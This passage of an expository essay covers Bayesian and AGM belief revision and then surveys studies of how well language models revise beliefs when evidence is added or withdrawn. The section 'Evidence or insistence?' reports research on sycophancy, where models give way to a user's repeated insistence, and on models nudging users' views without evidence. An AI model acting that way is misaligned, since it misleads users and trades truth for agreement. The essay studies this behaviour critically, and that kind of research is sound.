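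Suppose that in the minute between the two readings, somebody opens a closed door with probability 0.3 and closes an open one with probability 0.1. The robot now needs two steps to update its belief.

1. Prediction: before looking, it works out where the door is likely to be by now. Its credence in "closed" falls from 0.889 to 0.889 × 0.7 + 0.111 × 0.1 = 0.633.
2. Correction: it applies Bayes' rule to the "open" reading, which gives (0.633 × 0.2) / (0.633 × 0.2 + 0.367 × 0.9) = 0.28.

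The robot should take the corridor if its credence that the door is open exceeds two thirds. Given the same two readings, it takes the lift if the door stays in one position, but the corridor if people open and close the door.

The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. Let b be the old belief state, which assigns a probability to every state of the world, and b′ the new one. The probability of s′ given the observation is proportional to the probability of the observation in s′ times the predicted probability of s′. The prediction adds up all the ways of arriving at s′:

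b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Engineers call this calculation a belief update, but it performs both revision and update in the senses used here. The "open" reading could mean that the first reading was wrong or that someone has opened the door since. In the example, the robot's credence that the door was already open at the first reading rises from 0.11 to 0.20 (revision), and it assigns a probability of 0.53 to someone having opened it since (update). The robot only needs to know how often people use the door, whereas a logical agent has to know which kind of change it faces before it can choose a rule.

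A robot also accounts for its own actions in the prediction step. In *Class Meeting 03*, a robotics class exercise from the University of Chicago, a robot with a noisy camera is 75% sure that a door is open. Pushing opens a closed door 80% of the time, so after a push the robot predicts "open" with probability 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95. A camera reading of "open" then raises this to 0.98.

Failing to see something is also evidence. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent is in one of four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the others look alike. The agent initially assigns equal probability to squares 1, 2 and 4. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. It doesn't see the goal, so its probabilities for those squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, because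 an agent that keeps trying to move east and never sees the goal has probably been at the eastern end all along.

A belief state that the agent computes properly in this way contains everything in its history that is relevant to the present state, so it can discard past observations. The agent needs to store more than the most likely state, because it must know how uncertain it is to decide whether to look again. Suppose the delivery robot has a credence of 0.64 that a door is closed, and the door doesn't open or close in the meantime. The robot would then take the lift, which takes two minutes. A third reading would be "open" with probability 0.45, in which case the corridor would be the better choice, at 1.85 minutes on average. Averaged over both possible readings, the extra look saves about four seconds, so the robot should look again only if looking takes less time than that.

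### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Bayes' rule requires the robot to be certain of its evidence. But the robot might glimpse the sensor's display through glare and be only 70% sure that it says "closed". Richard Jeffrey's example was a gambler who looks at a cloudy sky, becomes more confident that the racecourse will be muddy, and so becomes more confident in a horse that runs well on mud, without becoming certain of anything. Jeffrey's rule covers such cases. If experience moves the credence in E to some number e, then

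new P(H) = P(H | E) × e + P(H | not E) × (1 − e)

In the table, the probability that the door is closed is 0.89 if the display reads "closed" and 0.18 if it reads "open". The robot's new credence that the door is closed is therefore 0.89 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.3 = 0.68. When e is 1, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey remarked that if being a Bayesian means always conditioning, "I'm no Bayesian".

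The rule assumes that the glimpse changes the credence in E but not credences conditional on E, an assumption known as rigidity. Leitgeb and Pettigrew show that without it, Jeffrey's rule conflicts with the aim of having accurate credences. Jonathan Weisberg objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that rigidity fails in ordinary perception. Someone sees a jelly bean that looks red and becomes more confident that it is red. If they then learn that the lighting is tricky, their confidence should drop, even though the lighting had no bearing on the bean's colour before they looked. Jeffrey's rule leaves the probability of tricky lighting given "red" and given "not red" unchanged, so the lighting stays irrelevant after the look.

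In practice, a robot's programmer can get around this problem by treating the camera image as the certain evidence, including the lighting among the things the robot is unsure about, and using Bayes' rule. This works as long as someone thought of the lighting. Philosophers are still looking for a more general solution. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) proposes a rule related to Jeffrey's that lets the conditional credences change when the agent learns something about how E came to be true.

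### Predicting one's own change of mind

A rational agent can't expect to become more confident, on average, than it is now. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the pieces of evidence it might receive, exactly one of which will arrive. Its average future credence in H is

P(E₁) P(H | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) P(H | Eₙ) = P(H & E₁) + … + P(H & Eₙ)
= P(H)

The first step is the definition of conditional probability, and the second holds because one of the Es must occur. Before its first reading, the robot has a 45% chance of ending up at 0.89 and a 55% chance of ending up at 0.18, which averages to 0.5, where it started. This is the martingale property. A robot that is 99% sure the door is closed should think its credence will probably rise a little at the next reading, with a small chance of a large fall, so the common summary "you can't predict the direction of your next change of mind" is slightly too strong.

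The property is useful because it allows a test of reasoning when nobody knows the right answers. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, compare a language model's credence at the start of its reasoning with its credence at the end, over many questions, and fit a straight line:

change in credence = β₁ × starting credence + β₀ + error

Their score, β₁, should be about zero if the property holds. A positive score means that high credences tend to move up relative to low ones, as they do in someone who reasons mainly to confirm a first impression. The scores for language models were mostly positive.

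The test can mislead in both directions. A robot that ignored all evidence would score a perfect zero because its credences would never change. An agent that followed Bayes' rule faultlessly could still get a positive score, because the proof takes averages using the agent's own probabilities, while the test uses what actually happens. Suppose the agent gives a credence of 0.6 to claims that are true nine times in ten, and 0.4 to claims that are true one time in ten. Good evidence would tend to push its credences further from 0.5, producing a positive score. In that case its accuracy should improve as it reasons. But He and colleagues found that larger departures from zero went with less accurate forecasts, which makes this explanation less likely.

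### Why change credences this way?

The older argument uses bets that lose money whatever happens, known as a Dutch book. Suppose the robot plans to move only to 0.8 after a "closed" reading, where Bayes' rule gives 0.89. A bookmaker who knows this offers it two tickets before the reading, both at prices the robot considers fair:

- The first costs $80 and pays $90 if the door is closed. The bookmaker refunds the price if the sensor reads "open".
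- The second costs $3.60 and pays $8 if the sensor reads "closed".

If the sensor reads "open", the robot gets its $80 back and has lost $3.60. If it reads "closed", the robot wins $8 on the second ticket, but now values the first at only 0.8 × $90 = $72. The bookmaker buys it back at that price, so the robot loses $8 on it and has again lost $3.60 overall. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) gives a similar set of three wagers that costs the bettor two cents in every case.

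This argument assumes that the robot will bet at odds that match its credences, though a person who hates gambling might reasonably refuse. It also assumes that the bookmaker knows the robot's plan. J. Dmitri Gallow points out in a 2019 paper (abstract on PhilArchive) that the theorems need substantial assumptions about which evidence the agent might receive. Many philosophers also feel that avoiding a loss of money is the wrong kind of reason for believing anything.

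The accuracy argument supports Bayes' rule without appealing to money. Suppose the robot would have credence p in "closed" after conditioning on a reading, but plans to adopt q. According to its current probabilities, the expected squared error of q given that reading is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², which is smallest when q = p. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an expected-accuracy argument of this kind in 2006. Its weakness is that the robot judges its plan by its own prior, so a robot with a bad prior will still expect Bayes' rule to work well, and may be wrong.

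Both arguments support making a plan in advance. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) states that if you know which set of possibilities your evidence will come from, you should plan to condition on whichever one you learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question whether you must then carry out the plan. That question matters little for a robot whose programmer writes the rule into its code, since the plan and its execution are the same thing, but it matters a great deal for a language model, which has no such line of code.

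Neither argument determines which prior an agent should start with. Someone who has seen a hundred black ravens can coherently expect the next one to be some other colour, if their prior was odd enough. The prior has much the same role here as the entrenchment ordering in AGM theory, since in both cases the rule determines the new beliefs only once somebody has supplied the prior or the ordering.

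### Where Bayes' rule runs into trouble

Suppose the robot's map lists the door as permanently locked, and the programmer therefore gives "open" a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so no evidence can raise it. The robot could watch a person walk through the doorway and still have a credence of zero that the door is open. The prediction step can raise a credence of zero, but only for facts that the robot's model allows to change. If the model gives a closed door a 0.3 chance of being opened within a minute, a credence of zero becomes 0.3 a minute later.

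Conditioning produces probabilities of zero, even if an agent follows the usual advice and assigns zero to no consistent proposition. Once the robot has conditioned on "the sensor reads 'closed'", its credence that the sensor read "open" is zero, and it can't undo this if it misread the display. Certainty also causes trouble when memory may be unreliable. In Frank Arntzenius's example, a coin toss decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, the guardians will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. She goes by the mountains and is certain of this on the way. When she arrives, her credence that she came by the mountains should drop to 0.5, even though nobody has altered her memory, but conditioning can never lower a certainty. A robot has the same problem if a stranger may have edited its memory file.

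A missing hypothesis can do as much damage as a probability of zero. If the robot starts at even odds and gets ten "closed" readings in a row, each favoring "closed" by 8 to 1, it ends up more than a billion to one sure that the door is closed. If the programmer had allowed a 1% chance that the sensor is stuck on "closed", the same readings would leave the robot only 92% sure.

The robot can't add the possibility later by conditioning, because it had no credence in that possibility to rescale. One proposal is to keep the ratios among the old hypotheses and add the new one, so that 1 : 2 becomes 1 : 2 : x. This seems sensible, but x still has to be set by judgement.

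A related error is to treat reports from a common source as independent. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, an agent may multiply in each reading separately only if the readings are independent given the true state of the world. If three colleagues message the robot that the door is closed, but all three are repeating one sensor reading, the robot should be 89% sure. If it counts the messages separately, it will be 99.8% sure. CEI Lab's course slides, *ECE4960 Fast Robots*, call these methods "surprisingly robust" in practice to violations of their assumptions. That robustness is encouraging for a robot with a slightly wrong sensor model, but it is much less likely to help an agent that reads the web, where one mistaken article can have hundreds of copies.

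The amount of computation required is another limit. Thirty doors that can each be open or closed have more than a billion possible arrangements, and the prediction step has to consider moves from each arrangement to every other. Choosing the best actions is harder still. According to *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving*, exact planning is PSPACE-complete, which means no known method avoids exponential growth in computing time. Even some problems with only a few states are too hard to solve exactly. As a remedy, the paper describes planning for a small set of representative belief states instead of all of them.

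Bayes' rule also doesn't cover what an agent learns by thinking. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity implied a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, and he rightly became more confident in the theory, although the observations were at least fifty years old. An ideal Bayesian would have known of the implication from the start. Any real agent learns by calculating, and a language model that reasons at length before answering does so constantly.

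### What credences and statements can each express

With credences, an agent can accumulate weak evidence, and the robot can weigh the chance that the door is closed against the minutes it would lose. Credences also remove the need for AGM's Success postulate, which requires the agent to believe whatever it hears. The robot can accept that the sensor reads "open" and still think the door is probably closed.

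Statements express ignorance better than probabilities do. A robot with no view about a door has no statement about it, whereas a credence of 0.5 could reflect a complete lack of information or a thousand evenly balanced observations. Bayes' rule also has no obvious counterpart to contraction. When the technician reports that the picture came from another floor, a robot that kept only its latest credence can't work out what it would have believed without the picture.

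Counting the robot as believing anything with a credence above, say, 0.9 can violate AGM theory, which requires beliefs to include everything that follows from them. Suppose the robot is 95% sure of each of three doors that it is closed, and these probabilities are independent. It then believes of each door that it is closed, but its credence that all three are closed is only 0.86, so it doesn't believe that all three are closed.

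Bayesian conditioning and AGM theory differ most sharply in how they handle contradictions. Rens (2016), in *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination*, notes that conditioning corresponds to expansion, which simply adds a belief, because Bayes' rule is undefined when the evidence had a probability of zero. AGM theory was built for cases where new information contradicts what the agent believes. A Bayesian can reply that an agent with sensible credences is rarely certain of anything, and so rarely meets a true contradiction. This reply is good for door sensors but weaker for an agent whose programmer has fixed some facts as certain.

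### Attempts to combine them

William Harper and Isaac Levi proposed that an agent should revise its certainties according to what are now called the AGM axioms and use probabilities for everything else. Gärdenfors wrote postulates for revising probabilities directly, which require the agent to condition on new information whenever it had given that information a probability above zero.

When new information has zero probability, Rens uses imaging, a method David Lewis introduced in 1976. Imaging moves each situation's probability to the most similar situations in which the new information is true. Suppose the robot is certain that exactly one of two doors is open, with 0.7 for east and 0.3 for west, and then learns that both doors are in the same position. Bayes' rule would divide by zero. Each old situation is one change away from "both open" and one from "both closed", so imaging splits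 its probability equally between them, and the robot ends at 0.5 for each. Imaging is an odd choice for revision because it changes every situation to fit the new information, which is how update works. Rens presents it only as a placeholder.

Craig Boutilier combined revision and update by ranking situations and events by plausibility instead of using probabilities. In Boutilier's example, borrowed from Robert Moore, you believe a beaker contains acid, but litmus paper dipped in it turns blue, which indicates a base. Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for update would force you to conclude that something strange had happened to the beaker, when the sensible conclusion is that it never held acid. Boutilier's method first predicts how the ranking will change and then applies AGM revision to the result, just as a POMDP agent predicts first and then corrects.

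Rens's framework computes a revised and an updated belief state separately, then mixes them using a weight called "ontic strength", the degree to which the agent takes the information to reflect a change in the world. For the robot's "open" reading, revision alone gives 0.64 for "closed", the calculation for a moving door gives 0.28, and mixing them with an ontic strength of 0.5 gives 0.46. The extra number seems to add little here, because the calculation for a moving door already allows for both a false first reading and a door that someone has opened, and weighs them by probabilities that an engineer could measure by watching the corridor.

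Rens's later proposal, *A Stochastic Belief Change Framework with an Observation Stream*, looks more useful for agents that keep notes. Each observation has an expected lifespan. "It is raining in Cape Town" might hold for four hours, after which it becomes a default assumption that newer observations can override. The framework also accepts partial information, such as "the door of room 1 is open at least 40% of the time", which a single credence can't express.

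## Do language models change their answers when, and only when, the evidence changes?

Nothing in a language model's code makes it follow Bayes' rule or keep track of its reasons. When its context includes a statement, a later message withdrawing that statement, and the model's own earlier answer, only experiments can show whether its next answer properly accounts for all three.

The model can make a mistake by changing a good answer or by keeping a bad one. Suppose it has told the delivery robot to take the lift because the corridor has a closed door and a wet floor. If only the report of the wet floor turns out to be wrong, the model should still recommend the lift, because the door is still closed. If both reports turn out to be wrong, it should switch to the corridor. A test has to include both situations, because a model that never changed its answer could pass the first and a model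 that always changed it could pass the second.

### Losing one reason and keeping another

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built an early test of this kind, Belief-R. In a typical question, the model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has an essay to finish. It concludes that she will study late there. Then it reads a third statement. In one version, the statement is that she will study late in the library if it stays open, and the expected answer becomes "She may or may not", because the library might close. In another, it is that she will study late there if she has textbooks to read, and the expected answer stays the same, because this only adds another possible reason to go.

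Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, on questions where new evidence should change the answer and questions where it should not. They averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds of question, and the best average was about 50%. A model that never changed its first answer would do as well, with 0% on the first kind and 100% on the second. Models that were better at changing their answers were usually worse at keeping them.

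The answer key is open to dispute, though. The question asks what necessarily follows from the statements, and in standard logic it still follows that she will study late in the library, whatever the third statement adds. Wilie and colleagues had five people vote on the correct answers and kept only the questions on which at least four agreed. Some of the models' "failures" may therefore be answers that follow standard logic but conflict with the voters' common sense.

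Park, Lim and Choi (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* by using a task in which simple rules determine the right answer. The model reads the scores of three candidates, such as 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, and learns that B has priority. It must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. It chooses B. A second message withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In a matching version, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change. The right response to the second message is contraction, and a truth maintenance system would check whether B has another justification.

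Park and colleagues gave this task to ten open-weight models (anyone can download their weights) with 4 to 32 billion weights each. Nearly all the models' first answers were right. After the withdrawal, their accuracy averaged 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same.

Few of the models were close to that 46.7%. Two OLMo models and a Mistral model almost never kept the right answer (0.2%, 0.4% and 5.4%), while Llama-3.1-8B kept it 91.1% of the time and Qwen3-32B 97.8%. Size was only part of the reason, since Qwen3-14B kept the right answer less often (17.1%) than the much smaller Qwen3-4B (29.2%).

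Park and colleagues also adapted three existing sets of questions. In bAbI, the model tracks people's movements. If Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the second report puts her back in the kitchen, while withdrawing the first leaves her in the garden. In FOLIO, the model judges whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises. Withdrawing "Anna is a teacher" should not affect the conclusion that Milo the cat is an animal. ProofWriter includes conclusions with two independent proofs, so one proof can still hold when the other fails. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with and without a short chain of thought (reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer).

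| Task | First answer | Should stay, no reasoning | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, no reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The FOLIO and ProofWriter figures are harder to interpret than the others. Many first answers were already wrong, so some of the later errors are due to bad logic. In both tasks, any answer that should change should become "unknown", so a model that says "unknown" after every withdrawal will look good at changing its mind. That may explain why the models did better on FOLIO when the answer should have changed (81.3%) than on the original question (63.1%).

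Written reasoning helped most when the answer should stay the same, but many errors remained. In one case, a candidate called S lost its priority but still had the highest score, 837. Two Gemma models stated the rule correctly but then chose X because it had "the highest score at 774", as if S itself had been withdrawn. In a ProofWriter case, Qwen3-32B correctly wrote that the statement could no longer be derived but then answered "false" instead of "unknown", treating what belief revision calls a contraction as a revision.

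Telling the models what to do made little difference. Park and colleagues told them, for example, to keep their previous answer if the remaining evidence still supported it. When the answer should stay the same and the model wrote no reasoning, instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points across five models and all four tasks. General advice to be careful and accurate raised it by 1.4 points. Average accuracy in those cases did not exceed 45.2% with any type of instruction.

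Further training on examples worked far better. With 500 to 1,000 examples per task, the same five models' average accuracy on answers that should stay the same rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on the candidate task and still changed its answer every time it should. But training on the candidate task alone raised accuracy on such answers by only 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter, and Llama-3.1-8B became worse on FOLIO. The models seem to have learned mainly how to do the task they were trained on, and much less about withdrawn evidence in general.

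Park and colleagues tested no frontier models. Qwen3-32B handles the candidate task almost perfectly, so much stronger models may well do the same, and the logic tasks would be a more informative test of them.

### Changing by the right amount

Evidence often makes a claim only somewhat more or less likely, and then the model has to shift its credence by the right amount. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, proposed a measure of this, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. Take two rival claims c₁ and c₂, such as "My favourite author is William Shakespeare" and "My favourite author is Jane Austen", and some evidence x, such as a stated preference for social observers. Then

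expected shift = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed shift = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

If a model follows Bayes' rule, the two are equal. The coefficient is the correlation between them over many claims and pieces of evidence. All the probabilities are the ones the model assigns to the relevant words, so the coefficient measures whether they are consistent with each other, and a model with absurd beliefs about Jane Austen's readers could still score well.

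Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons for each model they tested, across five model families. The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion weights. Larger models tended to be more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size.

However, a correlation does not measure the size of the shifts, so a model that always moved half as far as it should could score a perfect 1. Every model moved too little. For each unit of expected shift, the observed shift was between about 0.3 and 0.5 units in the models for which Imran and colleagues list figures. Suppose a model starts at 3 to 1 in favour of Shakespeare and assigns the evidence four times the probability if the person prefers Austen. By Bayes' rule, it should end at 4 to 3 in favour of Austen. With a shift of 0.48 units per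 unit expected, it ends at about 3 to 2 in favour of Shakespeare.

This sluggishness may come partly from the method. The phrases that served as evidence were much less likely than the authors' names and other claims, and the shifts were smallest where the evidence was least likely. The models had also been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. Imran and colleagues warn against extending the result to larger models and mention an earlier comparison that found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

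The best evidence on more recent models comes from biology. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) assembles 96,000 hypotheses, such as that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each it states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The right answer comes from an experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, whose result the model never sees. Half the hypotheses are true.

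Given one true and one false hypothesis, the frontier models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol would rate the true one higher about three times in four. But the average squared error of their probabilities was no lower than if they had always answered 0.5.

The trouble was partly in how the models changed their probabilities. On average, every model's probability rose after a supporting result, fell after a contrary one and barely moved after an inconclusive one, so the direction was right. Igoe and colleagues then converted each change into log odds and measured how much the real odds of the hypothesis being true rose with it. A slope, β, of 1 means the changes are the right size, and a slope below 1 means they are too large. The lowest value was 0.13, for Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning, so its changes were about eight times as large as they should have been. The highest was 0.89,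 for a version of the same model that Igoe and colleagues had trained by rewarding accurate probabilities. The frontier models were in between and also overreacted. The researchers work for Edison Scientific, which released the trained model, so they have an interest in this comparison, but they have published their data and code.

The findings that the small models of 2025 reacted too little and the frontier models of 2026 too much are not directly comparable, because they rest on different standards. Imran and colleagues compared a model's shift with the strength that the model itself gave the evidence, while Igoe and colleagues compared it with what turned out to be true. A model can react too little by the first standard and too much by the second. For example, if it takes a weak clue for an overwhelming one and then moves only half as far as an overwhelming clue would justify, it has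 still moved too far. Random variation in the stated probabilities would also push β below 1.

### Changing with no new evidence

Without new evidence, a model should generally keep its answer. Reasoning can still legitimately change it, but under the martingale property, the model's starting credence shouldn't predict the average change in that credence.

He et al. tested this with their Martingale Score, the slope of a line that predicts the change in a model's credence from its starting credence. They applied it to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and two Llama 4 models. The questions covered forecasts from prediction sites, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Since the models' stated confidence is unreliable, a separate model read each step of the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported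 a claim. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72).

When a model reasoned alone, 51 of 54 scores were positive, a sign of the tendency to confirm first impressions that He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. At a score of 0.103, a single step of reasoning widens the gap between a claim that starts at a credence of 0.9 and one that starts at 0.1 by about 0.08, and the effect can build up over many steps.

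Asking for critical thinking hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that request, 0.075 without any, and 0.082 when the prompt told the model to stick to its initial view, and these differences are smaller than the margins of error. When two copies of a model debated each other, the entrenchment disappeared for forecasts, but for decisions about papers the scores were higher than when a model reasoned alone. He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the reasoning models now in use.

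In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed even the reasoning. They asked a model to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context. Its own answers tell the model nothing new about the question, so its probabilities should not drift. If θₙ stands for the probabilities it gives to the options after n answers, the martingale property requires that

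E[θₙ₊ₖ | the first n answers] = θₙ

for any number k of further answers, where E is the average over the answers it might give. Llama-3.1-8B violated this on a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning problems. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled down.

Kim and colleagues found two ways to reduce the drift. One is to ask the model the question several times separately and put those "seed" answers in the prompt. The other is further training with the loss

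H(p̂⁽ᵏ²⁾, p̂⁽ᵏ¹⁾), where k₁ < k₂

Here p̂⁽ᵏ⁾ is an estimate of the model's probabilities k answers ahead, and H is cross-entropy, which grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The training holds the later probabilities fixed and moves the earlier ones towards them, so that the model starts with the probabilities it would have ended up with. Both methods reduced the drift in Llama-3.1-8B and in OLMo-3-7B, and they worked best together.

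A settled belief isn't necessarily a good one. Llama-3.1-8B got 78% of the CommonsenseQA questions right when asked once, but when it answered repeatedly without seed answers, the option it favoured overall was right only 50% of the time. Five seed answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Training and five seed answers together gave 77%, and the model's probabilities matched its real accuracy better than when it answered once. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct.

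### Evidence or insistence?

Suppose the robot's model reports that the corridor door is closed and a user replies, "No, it's open." The reply is some evidence that the door is open, since the user may be standing next to it. A good reasoner would weigh it by how likely the user is to know. If the user only repeats the claim more firmly, that adds very little evidence. A model that rightly keeps its answer after the first objection but changes it after the third is responding to the user's insistence. Researchers call a model's tendency to side with its user sycophancy. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) reports that earlier work by Sharma and colleagues found that training on human ratings makes models especially prone to it. One would expect this if raters reward agreement as well as truth.

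BeliefShift tries to separate the two causes of change over long relationships between a user and a model. It contains 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 conversations each, about health, politics, personal values and products. People wrote 40% of the histories and a language model generated the rest. In some conversations, the user meets new evidence and changes their mind. Others contain no new evidence and test whether the model nudges the user towards a different view. Annotators recorded the user's beliefs after each conversation, and the models had to estimate them.

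The most useful of the four measures is the Evidence Sensitivity Index:

ESI = share of evidence conversations with a clear change − share of no-evidence conversations with a clear change

"Change" here means a change in the model's estimate of what the user believes. An index of 1 would mean that the model changed its estimate every time there was evidence and never otherwise. When the models could look up earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.58, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small Llama-3 8B 0.19. All seven models tested were more likely to change their estimates when there was evidence than when there was none, but the size of the difference varied widely.

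Myakala and colleagues put more emphasis on a trade-off. GPT-4o was best at tracking users' real changes of mind (0.83, against 0.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) but worse at resisting drift (0.61 against 0.81). Their measure of resistance to drift makes this finding doubtful. For conversations without new evidence, they compare the direction in which the model's estimate moved with the direction in which the user's real belief moved, and subtract the average similarity from 1. If the user's belief didn't move, the model gets a perfect score whatever it did. If the belief did move, a model that tracks it accurately gets a low score. At least part of the trade-off could therefore come from penalising the models that track users best.

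A more basic limitation is that BeliefShift measures how well a model follows the user's beliefs. A model could do this perfectly whether it abandons its own correct answers under pressure or never gives way at all. To measure how readily a model gives way, researchers would need to ask it a question, present new evidence in some conversations and only repeated objections in others, and compare how often its answer changes. The seven models also date from 2024, so even the better-founded scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use in late 2026.

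### Acting on a belief that observation has refuted

An agent with a mistaken belief acts on it and may also write it into a memory file, whereas a chatbot gives a wrong answer. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld. In one example, the agent's latest observation includes a knife on the table in front of it, but the agent reasons that it still needs to find a knife and goes off to search for one. Wang and colleagues found that ignoring observations in this way was a leading cause of failed tasks.

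To see how it happens, they took 100 cases of neglect and asked the model a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact at three points: before the agent's action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. They did not rely on the model's reply, but on the raw scores ℓ that it gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word:

belief = [ℓ(yes | history) − ℓ(no | history)] − [ℓ(yes | no history) − ℓ(no | no history)]

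The second bracket removes any leaning towards "yes" that the question itself produces. Wang and colleagues then reversed the sign where the true answer was "no", so a positive number always means a correct belief.

The average was close to zero before the action but strongly negative after it, even though no result had arrived yet. The model had formed a firm and false expectation of what the action would do. When the result contradicted that expectation, the belief improved slightly but stayed on the wrong side of zero. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. These agents carried out the prediction step of the two-step Bayesian calculation for a changing world but mostly skipped the correction step.

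Wang and colleagues also added a plain description of the environment's true state to the agents' context. The agents then held correct beliefs and completed more of the tasks. The observation in their context already included the critical fact, so the agents evidently could use it once something drew attention to it.

Their remedy makes the agent do this for itself. After each action, it writes down what it expects to have happened, compares this with the observation, and writes a new summary of the situation to work from. This raised the success rate of small Qwen models trained to use it by an average of 10.4 percentage points. In the most striking case, a model with 3 billion weights went from 13.7% to 45.3% on unfamiliar tasks in another simulator, ScienceWorld. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that received only instructions, gained 3.3 points on average. Simply telling DeepSeek V3.2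 to reflect several times gave a lower success rate on ALFWorld (46.3% against 49.8%), even though it used more text.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the surprise the agent registers when its prediction fails. That explanation needs more support, because in their formula for the method the agent already has the new observation when it writes its "prediction". The benefit could come from having to compare the prediction with the observation in writing. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only frontier model they tested, and its smaller gain could mean either that stronger models have less inertia or that instructions work less well than training.

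### One cause or several?

Some of these models give up beliefs too easily and others hold on to them too long. One possible explanation is that each model has its own fixed readiness to change its mind. The trade-off in Belief-R fits this idea, as do the results for Gemma-3-4B on the candidate task. Written reasoning raised Gemma's accuracy from 61.7% to 97.5% when the answer should stay the same and lowered it from 55.8% to 43.2% when it should change.

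Qwen3-14B does not fit this pattern, as it changed its answer far too often on one task and too rarely on the other. On the candidate task, it always changed its answer when it should have, but kept it only 17.1% of the time when it should have. On the bAbI task, it kept its answer 88.8% of the time when it should have, but changed it only 56.2% of the time when it should have. When it wrote out its reasoning, it scored above 94% on both tasks, both when it should have changed its answer and when it should have kept it. Both errors apparently arose because the model answered without reassessing what the remaining evidence supported, and the task determined which error it made.

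Models overreact to some changes and respond too little to others. The difference between changes that a message announces, such as a withdrawal, and those that models have to notice for themselves, such as a knife on a table, can't fully explain this. The agents in ALFWorld did improve when a plain statement repeated what they had already observed. But models responded too little to the withdrawals in bAbI, which were just as explicit as those in the candidate task, where models overreacted.

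A failure to recalculate does not explain every error. Written reasoning gave almost no benefit on Belief-R, and the entrenchment that He and colleagues found occurs within the reasoning itself. Reasoning seems to help when a question requires a short calculation, such as comparing three scores, but otherwise it lets a model build a case for what it already thought.

Judging the strength of evidence seems to be a separate skill. It is also the only one of these problems on which the experiments tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Nobody withdrew evidence from these two models or argued with them, so their overreaction to biological results doesn't show that they would also drop a well-supported answer. A model can also overreact and become more entrenched at the same time. If one weak argument moves its confidence from 0.7 to 0.9, it has overreacted to the argument and become surer of its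 initial belief.

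## Can agents correct what they keep between tasks?

Most of the experiments so far lasted only one conversation. But a delivery robot works in the same building for months, so it has to remember on Thursday what it learned on Monday. It can keep this information in notes that a program copies back into its context, or in the weights of its language model. The agent can usually change the notes itself, but its developer ordinarily changes the weights.

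### How a memory store works

Models make poorer use of text far back in a long context. *Mem0* (2025) gives this as one reason to store only selected information outside the context, rather than putting the robot's whole history into it every time. In a typical store, a language model picks out facts worth keeping, such as "Accounts is in room 214", and the program saves each one as a dated note. It also computes the note's embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When the robot has a question, the program computes the question's embedding and copies the few notes with the closest embeddings into the context.

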